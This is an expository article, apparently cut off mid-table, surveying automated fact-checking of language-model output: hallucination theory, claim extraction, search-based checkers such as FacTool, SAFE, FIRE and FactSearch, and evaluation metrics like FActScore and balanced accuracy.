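# Fact-checking generated text with tool-using and LoRA-tuned language models

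## What a fact-checking model is given and what it returns

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text, but some of it is false. Automated fact-checking uses a program to find the false parts. The model that wrote the text is called the generator, and the model or system that judges it is called the checker. The same model can do both jobs. A developer can give a checker tools, mainly a search engine, or train it further to judge text. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for this training by freezing the model's existing weights and training a small set of added ones.

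Suppose a user asks a generator about the history of the toaster and gets this made-up paragraph:

> General Electric applied for a patent on its D-12 electric toaster in 1909. A Scottish scientist, Alan MacMasters, had already invented the electric toaster in 1893. The first customer to take a D-12 home made rye toast with it.

Each sentence makes a claim, which is a statement, usually of a single fact, that a checker can assess separately from the surrounding text. For each claim, the checker returns a verdict, ideally with the evidence behind it. It should return "supported" for the patent claim, since the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, an article on a long-running internet hoax, reports that Frank Shailor submitted the patent on General Electric's behalf in 1909. It should return "refuted" for the MacMasters claim, since the same article reports that no such inventor existed and that a student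 put a friend's name into Wikipedia's toaster article in 2012 as a joke. It should return "not enough information" for the rye toast claim. The customer may have made rye toast, but nobody seems to have recorded it, so no search is likely to settle the matter.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement in generated text that is false or that its sources do not support. The MacMasters sentence and the rye toast detail are both hallucinations, and the rye toast detail has no source.

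Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation compares writing with sorting. Divide all plausible strings of text into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$, and ask a classifier to tell them apart on a half-and-half mix. A language model can act as that classifier if one counts as valid every string to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

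$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text lacks a birthday, no pattern helps the model guess it, the classifier does little better than a coin, and the bound forces errors in the writing. A related result puts a number on this: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

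Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way most benchmarks are scored. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing never lowers the score.

By the same argument, a checker that has only the generator's training can't tell a true birthday from a false one any better than the generator can, so it needs outside evidence for facts of that kind.

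### Groundedness and world factuality

Checking a claim can mean checking its groundedness or its world factuality. A claim is grounded if the given documents support it, whether or not it is true. World factuality is whether the claim is true, judged against any information that can be found.

The toaster hoax shows the difference between groundedness and world factuality. From 2013 until 2022, Wikipedia carried a full article on MacMasters, with references. A generator that summarised it faithfully would have written that he invented the toaster. A groundedness checker given the article should have returned "supported", although the claim was false. More documents would not necessarily have helped. The BBC counts more than a dozen books that named MacMasters as the inventor, and the hoaxer cited media coverage of his own hoax as proof of it. In 2020, a checker with a search engine would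 quite possibly have called the claim supported. In practice, a verdict on world factuality is often a verdict on groundedness in the search results.

An answer can also be true but ungrounded. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document says Google was founded in 2001, but the model gives the correct year, 1998.

A checker built from a language model can confuse the two questions because it also draws on what it learned in training. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that models sometimes keep a wrong belief despite correct evidence, and sometimes accept fluent but false evidence. A groundedness checker trained on text about the toaster hoax might reject the summary of the Wikipedia article because the claim is false, even though its task is only to check whether the article supports the summary.

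Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and treats truth as a separate matter. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, that answer is false after the Paris games of 2024, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. Anyone comparing published hallucination rates first has to check which definition each study used.

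The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations helps in reading verdicts. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, illustrate it with a source text that dates the first approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the source doesn't mention those trials. The verdict should be "refuted" for the date and "not enough information" for the claim about the trials, which may be true.

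### From text to verdict

A checker works in a fixed order. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides the work into extracting the claims, retrieving evidence, and producing a justification with a verdict. A person or program then has to act on the verdict.

A fact-checking model is first given a claim, which can be a whole sentence or part of one. The MacMasters sentence could stay whole or be split into separate claims about the inventor, nationality and date. Smaller claims locate an error more precisely but require more checks. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model trained for checking, calculates the number of checks for a set of generated biographies, each with 110 to 150 words and 26 to 41 separate facts. With five documents for each fact, one biography needs 130 to 205 checks.

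The checker judges a claim against evidence, meaning passages or tool results. In *MiniCheck*, the model reads one document $D$ and one claim $c$ and computes a score $M(D,c)$. The claim is labeled "supported" if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. When there are several documents, the claim gets the highest of their scores, so one supporting document is enough.

The possible verdicts vary. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large dataset of claims about Wikipedia, established three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC, a later dataset of real-world claims, adds a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. *MiniCheck* has only supported and unsupported, so it would give the toaster hoax and the rye toast the same label, and a reader could not tell which claim was disproved and which could not be checked.

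Even with three labels, annotators need rules for borderline claims. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. They told their annotators to choose "not enough information" rather than "refuted", the label most people would pick, because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule that out.

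Errors can also occur between the reasoning and the label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that was given the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. It had the right passage and reasoned correctly that the passage refuted the claim, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, a validation rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

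The verdict can serve as a warning to the reader, or as a reason to correct or withhold the sentence. Developers can also use verdicts to train the generator further.

### Supplied evidence and evidence the checker must find

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between offline and online verification. In offline verification, the checker is given the evidence and only has to read it, as when it checks a generated summary against the original report. In online verification, the checker starts with only the claim, as when it checks an answer that a chatbot gave from memory.

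Once the model has evidence, it compares the claim with that text in both settings, but online verification is much harder. Pavlíček and colleagues ran 293 claims through one model twice. The system first searched small stores that held only passages from the datasets' own reference evidence, then searched the full collections, which for the Wikipedia claims meant some twenty million passages. With a single search per claim, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower in the second run, depending on the dataset. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence their systems had retrieved with evidence that human annotators had picked, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. Offline accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker will do when it has to search.

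### What tools add and what training adds

Some tools supply facts that the model lacks. A model whose training ended in 2023 cannot work out by reasoning who won medals at the 2024 Olympics, but it can find the results with a search engine. Search also helps with obscure facts that the training text mentioned once or never, where Kalai and colleagues expect generators to fail. Other tools handle tasks that the model does unreliably. A calculator does arithmetic, and a code runner shows whether a program behaves as the generator described.

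Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, makes a model better at judging claims. *MiniCheck* provides the clearest evidence by comparing two versions of one small base model with 770 million weights. After training on 163,000 examples of general logical inference, the model averaged 61.4% in balanced accuracy, a score on which guessing earns 50%. After training on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic fact-checking cases, it averaged 74.7%. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, reached 75.3% at more than 400 times the cost. Every test claim came with its document, so the 13-point gain comes mainly from better reading rather than knowledge of the world. LoRA does this kind of training with fewer computing resources.

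Search and training can be combined because they fix different failures. In the small-store run of Pavlíček and colleagues, the search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that should have received a definite verdict. The judging model had the full evidence for 33 of them, so more searching would not have helped there. Training the judging model, however, cannot make up for a decisive passage that the search never finds. A model by He and colleagues combined both remedies. It used a search engine during training and was rewarded both for choosing the right label and for citing the right evidence, which improved its label accuracy by up to 22%.

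### Measuring a checker

In a hypothetical example, a checker gives each of 1,000 claims a suspicion score, and people have separately established that 900 are supported and 100 are not.

| Suspicion score | Unsupported claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 18 |
| Middle | 20 | 72 |
| Low | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Let the checker flag every claim with a high or middle score. It then flags 80 unsupported claims, rightly, and 90 supported ones, wrongly.

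- Precision is the share of flagged claims that deserve the flag: 80 of 170, or 47%.
- Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of supported claims that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on unsupported claims (80%) and on supported ones (90%): 85%.

Plain accuracy would be 89%. A checker that never flags anything would score 90%, because nine in ten claims are supported, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Researchers therefore prefer balanced accuracy when one label is much more common.

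Precision also depends on the share of claims that lack support. If half of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with the same recall and false positive rate would flag 400 claims correctly and 50 wrongly, and its precision would rise to 89%. A test set with many unsupported claims can therefore make a checker seem far less prone to false alarms than it is in use.

Users can raise the threshold so that the checker flags only high scores, which increases precision to 77% (60 of 78) but reduces recall to 60%. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly drawn unsupported claim has a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn supported one, with ties counting half. In the table, the unsupported claim scores higher in 76.8% of pairs and ties in 20.8%, so the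 AUC is 0.872. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, but even a good AUC does not indicate where to set the threshold.

Some papers treat "supported" as the positive label instead. The same checker then has a precision of 98%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy and AUC do not change.

### From human claims to generated text

Early fact-checking research used claims that people wrote. In 2014 Vlachos and Riedel collected 106 of them from fact-checking websites such as PolitiFact, too few to train a model on. The later FEVER dataset contains 185,445. Its annotators turned sentences from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia into short claims, altered many of them, and labelled the results in a separate round. Thorne and colleagues also built a first checker for FEVER, which retrieved pages, selected sentences from them and then chose a label, an order that became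 the standard design. It chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to provide the right evidence.

Chatbots changed what fact-checking models are given. A claim in the older FEVER dataset averages 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) and can be checked as it is, but a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, with no claims marked and no evidence attached. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a checker that uses search and other tools. Pavlíček and colleagues were still testing on FEVER in November 2026, so part of what researchers know about checking machine-written text comes from sentences that people wrote for fact-checking tests.

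## Splitting a text into claims and searching for evidence

FacTool, a tool-using checker built by Chern and colleagues in 2023, works in five steps: it extracts claims from the text, generates queries for each claim, sends the queries to tools, collects the evidence they return, and checks whether each claim agrees with that evidence. Later checkers that search the web mostly follow the same order.

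### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Jupiter, and the answer includes this sentence:

> It is less dense than Saturn, with a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre.

Both claims come from the answers Chern and colleagues used to test FacTool, though the wording here is made up. The density figure is right, but the comparison is wrong because Saturn's density is about 0.69 grams per cubic centimetre.

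The checker first extracts the claims. FacTool does this with a prompt, a written instruction telling a language model to list every claim in the text, each in fewer than 15 words. The sentence yields two claims, "It is less dense than Saturn" and "It has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre".

The checker has to replace "it" with "Jupiter" before searching for evidence on either claim, because "it" could refer to anything. This step, called decontextualisation, adds whatever a claim needs to make sense outside its paragraph. FacTool extracts and rewrites claims in one prompt, while some later systems use a separate prompt for each task.

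Next, the model writes two search queries for each claim. The prompt asks for "skeptical" queries and gives examples, such as "Who is the CEO of twitter?" for the claim that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter. For the claim about Jupiter's density, good queries would be "Is Jupiter denser than Saturn?" and "Jupiter Saturn density". The query "Why is Jupiter less dense than Saturn?" would assume what the checker is supposed to test. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) reports that such presuppositions make verdicts inconsistent, and that avoiding them improves performance by up to 2–5%. Rewording a prompt can by itself shift a model's performance by 3–6%.

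FacTool then sends the queries to Google, which returns short snippets rather than whole pages, and passes the snippets to the judging model. *Self-Checker* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) adds a selection step, in which a module reads the retrieved passages and keeps only the sentences that bear on the claim. In this case, it should keep only the sentences that give the two densities.

Finally, a model compares the claim with the evidence, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. It should reject the comparison with Saturn and accept the density of 1.33. In 2023, FacTool failed on both claims, even with GPT-4 as the judge. It had enough evidence for the comparison but didn't work out which planet was denser. Some sources gave the density as 1.326 and others as 1.33, and the model apparently treated the rounding as a disagreement.

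FacTool always runs its steps in the same order. Self-Checker instead has a "policy agent", a language model that chooses each action from a fixed list, such as writing queries or requesting a verdict, based on the progress so far. Checkers in which a model chooses the next step are often called agentic, and later developers have trained small models specifically for this. Li and colleagues also built a test set, BingCheck, by having human annotators correct Self-Checker's output. It contains 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, with an average of 9.7 claims each. At two queries per claim, an average answer would need about 19 searches.

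### Different claims for different kinds of text

A fact of under 15 words is a sensible unit for an encyclopaedic answer but a poor one for a computer program. Chern and colleagues therefore define a claim separately for each of four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | What counts as a claim | Tool | When the claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | A single fact | Google Search | A language model judges that the snippets support it |
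| Code | The whole code snippet | Python | Its outputs match those of freshly written solutions |
| Mathematics | One calculation with its result | Python | The program gets the same result |
| Literature reviews | A paper's title, authors and year | Google Scholar | All three match the record |

Code takes the most work to check. No web page is likely to confirm that a new program is correct, so FacTool has a language model write three test inputs and three new solutions to the same problem. It runs the solutions on each input, treats the most common output as correct, and passes the original program if its outputs match. If the new solutions share a mistake, FacTool treats their wrong output as correct, as happened in one test problem where every new solution mishandled the number zero.

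Chern and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the claims without any tools, after showing it three worked examples. They treat "true" as the positive label, so their headline scores mostly reflect how the methods handle true claims. Their published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to calculate what happened to the false ones as well:

| Kind of text | True claims passed, FacTool | True claims passed, GPT-4 alone | False claims caught, FacTool | False claims caught, GPT-4 alone |
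|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 85% | 86% | 80% | 61% |
| Code | 95% | 96% | 77% | 38% |
| Mathematics | 98% | 97% | 100% | 66% |
| Literature reviews | 91% | 88% | 100% | 35% |

The checker caught many more false claims with tools, and the share of true claims it accepted hardly changed. The improvement was largest for citations, where GPT-4 without tools accepted about two thirds of the false ones. An invented title can sound like a real one, so the obvious check is to look it up. The samples are small (only 38 false calculations) and the models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to current models. The pattern makes sense for newer models too, because a lookup or a calculation gives the checker evidence beyond how plausible a claim sounds.

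A fact-checker can judge every claim correctly and still miss many bad answers. In one of the mathematics problems, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. ChatGPT used the wrong method, multiplying the total number of glasses by $5, but its multiplication was correct, and FacTool checks only calculations. FacTool caught every wrong calculation in the test but still passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions. In literature reviews, it checks that a cited paper exists but not whether it is suitable to cite.

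Search also helps little when the model judging the claims misinterprets the results. When Chern and colleagues ran FacTool with ChatGPT instead of the stronger GPT-4, its accuracy on question-answering claims was 74%, slightly below the 76% that ChatGPT reached without search. In one case, the model concluded that the modern fortune cookie was not invented in the United States, but cited evidence that a man had created it in San Francisco.

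### Scoring a whole text

Once a checker has a verdict on each claim, it can grade the text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed the measure that much later work adopted. They split a text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic facts, meaning single-fact claims, and calculate the share that a knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

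The term in the sum is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. One of the two facts in the Jupiter sentence is supported, so the sentence would score 50%.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the text and Wikipedia as the source because they roughly fit these assumptions. The score therefore measures how much of a text Wikipedia supports, rather than how much of it is true.

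Human annotators scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58%. PerplexityAI, which had a search engine and could have copied from the right page, got 72%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rarely mentioned facts.

Paying people to check one biography cost $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version and reported an error below 2%. This error is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of texts, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Even labelling facts at random would give a score of 50%, only 8 points from ChatGPT's true score. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared individual verdicts. On 786 facts from biographies, FActScore's automatic verdicts agreed with those of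 human annotators 70% of the time.

The annotators could use the whole internet, while FActScore checked each biography against one Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's, so FActScore marked it as unsupported.

### Repeated searches and the "superhuman" claim

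SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, searches Google for evidence instead of relying on a single page. It splits a text into facts, rewrites each one to stand alone, and drops those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes and runs one query at a time, five by default. It then determines whether the collected results support the fact.

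VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It cost about a twentieth as much as the raters. The developers wrote that such systems can reach "superhuman" performance at rating.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". His objection is reasonable, because the sample shows only that SAFE usually beat these raters when the two disagreed, and nobody had tested it against professional fact-checkers. The sample also leaves out any facts that SAFE and the raters both got wrong.

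Zhao and colleagues later tested SAFE against more careful raters. Three annotators independently checked each of 786 facts, and SAFE agreed with the majority view 84% of the time. SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per text when it ran one step at a time. Their own checker, BAFE, looks at a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only for facts that the page doesn't support. It agreed with the annotators 89% of the time, took 7 minutes and cost $0.07 per text.

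SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates, and the extra results may sometimes have misled the judge. BAFE begins with Wikipedia, which suits biographies, so its lead might shrink on other subjects. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that more searching means better checking.

### How splitting goes wrong

All of these systems depend on splitting the text accurately. If the splitter changes the meaning of a claim, the checker will search for evidence on, and judge, a claim the generator never made.

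Language models split text at roughly the same points as people do. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences. A matching count doesn't show that the claims are good, though. In *VERISCORE* (2024), annotators preferred claims from SAFE's extraction prompt over those from VERISCORE's own prompt in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

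Claims commonly lose context when a text is split. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a sentence saying that, in a podcast on electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulations. A splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". This claim makes sense alone, but a search could find Smith opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare. The checker would then reject the claim even though the source sentence was true.

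Human readers are unreliable judges of whether a claim has enough context. They may, for example, object to harmless gaps. A claim that "the court" stopped the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency doesn't name the court, but it can only mean the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson instead propose writing a second version of the claim with all the available context, gathering evidence for each version separately, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the missing context matters.

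The wording of a claim can also matter when it doesn't change the verdict. For example, a sentence might describe Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, as the architect of the administration's immigration policies. If the splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. The checker would return "supported" for both versions, but for the shortened one it would show the reader evidence about the wrong man.

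The splitter Claimify tries to avoid such errors by sometimes refusing to split a sentence. It first removes anything that can't be verified, such as opinions. It then looks for ambiguity and checks whether readers would probably agree on one meaning given the surrounding text. If they wouldn't, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even if other parts of it are clear, so some checkable statements never reach the checker. When Claimify adds context, it puts the addition in square brackets so that a reader can see which words the model inferred.

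Splitting also has no natural stopping point. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains two claims, but a splitter could also extract "at least one state has banned plastic bags" and even "California exists". Such claims are true but nearly useless, and a formula that weights all facts equally counts them as much as any other. If a splitter added "Jupiter has a density", "Saturn has a density" and "Saturn exists" to the two claims in the Jupiter sentence, the score would rise from 50% to 80% with the error still in place. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier research in which trivial claims inflated precision in this way. FacTool's prompt slightly encourages such claims, since one of its examples extracts both "Tinder only displays the last photos" and "Tinder only displays the last 34 photos" from the same sentence.

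The hardest texts to check are those that mislead even though every claim in them is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores well because nearly everything in it is accurate. It explains that Mary was excluded from the succession and declared illegitimate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen, so the checker has no claim about this to judge. Min and colleagues also warn that FActScore may not suit human writing that deceives by implication.

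A splitter can create a similar gap by dropping the link between two facts. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example of a company that bought two startups as part of its move into healthcare. The purchase and its purpose are separate claims, and evidence for the purchase doesn't establish the purpose. VeriTrail shows the judge both parts but asks for a verdict on the original claim, and returns "fully supported" only if every part has support. The splitting prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify relationships within a sentence before it writes any claims. A second prompt then checks that the claims preserve them. Both approaches help with links that the sentence states, but would do little about links that it only implies.

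### Whether splitting improves verdicts

Given these faults, it isn't obvious that a checker should split sentences at all. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that splitting improved verdicts in some earlier studies and worsened them in others. In *MiniCheck*'s experiments, splitting claims into atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. One explanation, which *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* also cites, is that simpler claims help weak judges more than strong ones, which can already check three facts at once.

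*CREDENCE* (2026) describes a case in which splitting did help. A scientific claim combined three findings about brain cells, and strong evidence for two of them hid an error in the third. Once the splitter separated the findings, the checker reached the correct verdict.

The verdict on a claim depends on how the checker combines the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* takes the majority label, so a claim with two supported parts and one refuted part would normally be labelled supported. The *MiniCheck* experiment required every part to have support, which is closer to what most readers would want but lets errors accumulate. If a checker is right about 95% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will pass an entirely true answer with ten claims only 60% of the time. FacTool with GPT-4, for example, passed 85% of the true question-answering claims but only 61% of the answers in which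 every claim was true.

The most informative experiment varied the evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. An open model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original rumours under different conditions. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

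| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

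Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable label. In the best result, people supplied both. With hand-picked evidence but no labels, splitting did slightly worse than leaving the rumour whole. The last row, by far the worst, is the closest to an ordinary checker, which has to label the sub-claims itself and often gives the judge a single set of search results for all of them.

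Two other datasets had no hand-picked evidence for the sub-claims, so for these the model received unlabelled sub-claims with all the evidence repeated. Its score dropped from 0.755 to 0.688 on one dataset and hardly changed on the other.

FacTool and SAFE run a separate search for each claim, so each part of a text can get its own evidence. Splitting also helps locate errors in a long answer. But there is little reason to split a short claim that already comes with a document.

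### Searching only when the model is unsure

FacTool writes a fixed number of queries for every claim, and SAFE runs a fixed number of searches, whether the claim concerns the capital of France or an obscure court case. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model decide when it has seen enough. At each step their system takes the claim $c$, the evidence collected so far $E$, and whatever the model remembers from training $k$, and does one of two things:

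$$f(c, E, k) = \begin{cases} \text{give a verdict} & \text{if confident} \\ \text{write another query} & \text{if not confident} \end{cases}$$

$E$ starts empty, so the model can give a verdict from memory without any search. If the model returns a query instead, FIRE runs it, adds the results to $E$, and asks again. After a set number of searches, the model must give a verdict with the evidence it has. Models tend to repeat their queries even when prompted not to, so FIRE can also stop when consecutive queries are nearly identical.

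Xie and colleagues compared several checkers on 559 claims from three datasets, including FacTool's question-answering claims (FacTool-QA) and a sample of BingCheck. The table gives balanced accuracy, calculated from their results for true and false claims, and the combined cost of the model and searches per 1,000 claims.

| Checker | Model | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
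| FacTool | GPT-4o | 73.5% | 63% | 68% | $50.90 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o | 82.5% | 70% | 75% | $16.60 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | 79.5% | 70% | 77.5% | $7.10 |
| FIRE, no search | GPT-4o | 70.5% | 70.5% | 77.5% | $3.00 |
| FacTool | GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 57.5% | 71.5% | $9.20 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | 80.5% | 60% | 75% | $6.00 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | 73.5% | 63% | 79% | $0.60 |
| FIRE, no search | GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 61% | 73.5% | $0.20 |

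Averaged over the three datasets, FIRE and SAFE perform about equally well with either model. FIRE costs less than half as much as SAFE with GPT-4o and about a tenth as much with GPT-4o-mini, mostly because it runs fewer searches. The price Xie and colleagues paid per search implies that SAFE ran five searches per claim, while FIRE ran about one per claim with GPT-4o and one for every three claims with GPT-4o-mini.

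The average includes two datasets, FELM-WK and BingCheck, on which GPT-4o did as well with no search, which suggests that it already knew most of the facts. These datasets are a weak test of a rule for skipping searches, because skipping them doesn't hurt performance there. SAFE beat FIRE on FacTool-QA, which depends more on outside knowledge. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE caught 79% of the false claims in that dataset and FIRE caught 59%.

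It is also worrying that the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, searched less often than GPT-4o. If confidence tracked knowledge, it should have searched more. Its confidence also depended on how it was allowed to answer, even though the claims and its knowledge of them stayed the same. It judged most BingCheck claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most of them when Xie and colleagues forbade written reasoning.

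Requiring a search doesn't clearly solve this. On a separate set of 631 claims, Xie and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini search at least once before each verdict, which nearly doubled the cost of searching. The share of false claims it caught rose from 74% to 78%, but the share of true claims it passed fell from 84% to 81%.

Of 135 FIRE failures examined by hand, 16 came from errors in the model's memorized knowledge, 30 from missing or inaccurate evidence, and 26 from faulty or overly strict reasoning. Most of the others came from debatable claims and poor test data, such as a claim that consisted only of the name Elvis Presley.

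Sixteen is a small number, but a confident wrong memory is an especially bad failure because the checker runs no search, so nothing contradicts the memory and the reader gets a verdict with no evidence to inspect. Skipping the search is a reasonable shortcut for common knowledge, but not for recent events or little-known people.

### FactSearch and the pipeline in 2026

Some recent developers train the searching model, as He and colleagues did with Veri-R1. Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, keep FacTool's design almost unchanged, including its two queries per claim, but replace the search engine. They worry that commercial search services change their rankings without notice, so a researcher can't tell whether a checker's verdict changed because of its reasoning or its search results. FactSearch runs its own copy of SearXNG, an open-source program that sends each query to several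 engines, including Brave and DuckDuckGo, and merges the results. The user can see the queries, sources and reasoning behind each verdict.

In one demonstration, FactSearch extracted five claims from an answer, correctly flagged "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" as not factual, and scored the answer at 60%. In another, it flagged a claim by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection. The sources it found showed that this varies with the disease and the vaccine.

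Searches through SearXNG are free, and Fang and Mackenzie estimate that the language model costs $0.018 for an answer with five claims. That is about $3.60 per 1,000 claims. There is no charge if the user runs an open model locally.

Fang and Mackenzie tested FactSearch on FacTool's question-answering set. Its accuracy on claims was 91% with GPT-4 and 93% with the newer GPT-5.2, compared with 84% for FacTool. The improvement is uncertain because the test covers only 50 answers and the FacTool figures are copied from 2023 rather than measured again.

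The gain also seems to come from accepting more claims. The published figures for GPT-4 imply that FactSearch passed 95% of the true claims, against FacTool's 85%, but caught only 75% of the false ones, against FacTool's 80%. For whole answers, precision (the share of approved answers that deserved approval) fell from 87.5% to 76.9%, so more of the approved answers contained errors. Fang and Mackenzie attribute the fall to stricter checking when sources conflict and call it the safer way to fail, but stricter checking would normally raise precision.

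The GPT-5.2 results are even harder to interpret. They imply that about 94% of the claims in that run were true, compared with 79% in the GPT-4 run, so the two runs don't seem to have covered the same claims.

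## When the evidence is missing, conflicting or planted

A checker can read its evidence correctly and still give a wrong verdict if the evidence is missing, outdated or false. This is unlikely for a claim about Jupiter's density, which many reliable pages give, but much more likely for one about what happened in a small town last week.

### More verdicts, more mistakes

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM, write 92 stories from prompts that contained something false, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or a tennis final on the wrong date. They split the stories into claims by hand, which rules out the splitting errors described earlier, and looked up each claim themselves. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five Google results for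 each claim.

| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, memory only | True claims, with search | False claims, memory only | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 (87%) | 112 (68%) | 206 (39%) | 381 (72%) |
| Wrong | 4 (2%) | 24 (15%) | 29 (5%) | 68 (13%) |
| None | 18 (11%) | 29 (18%) | 297 (56%) | 83 (16%) |

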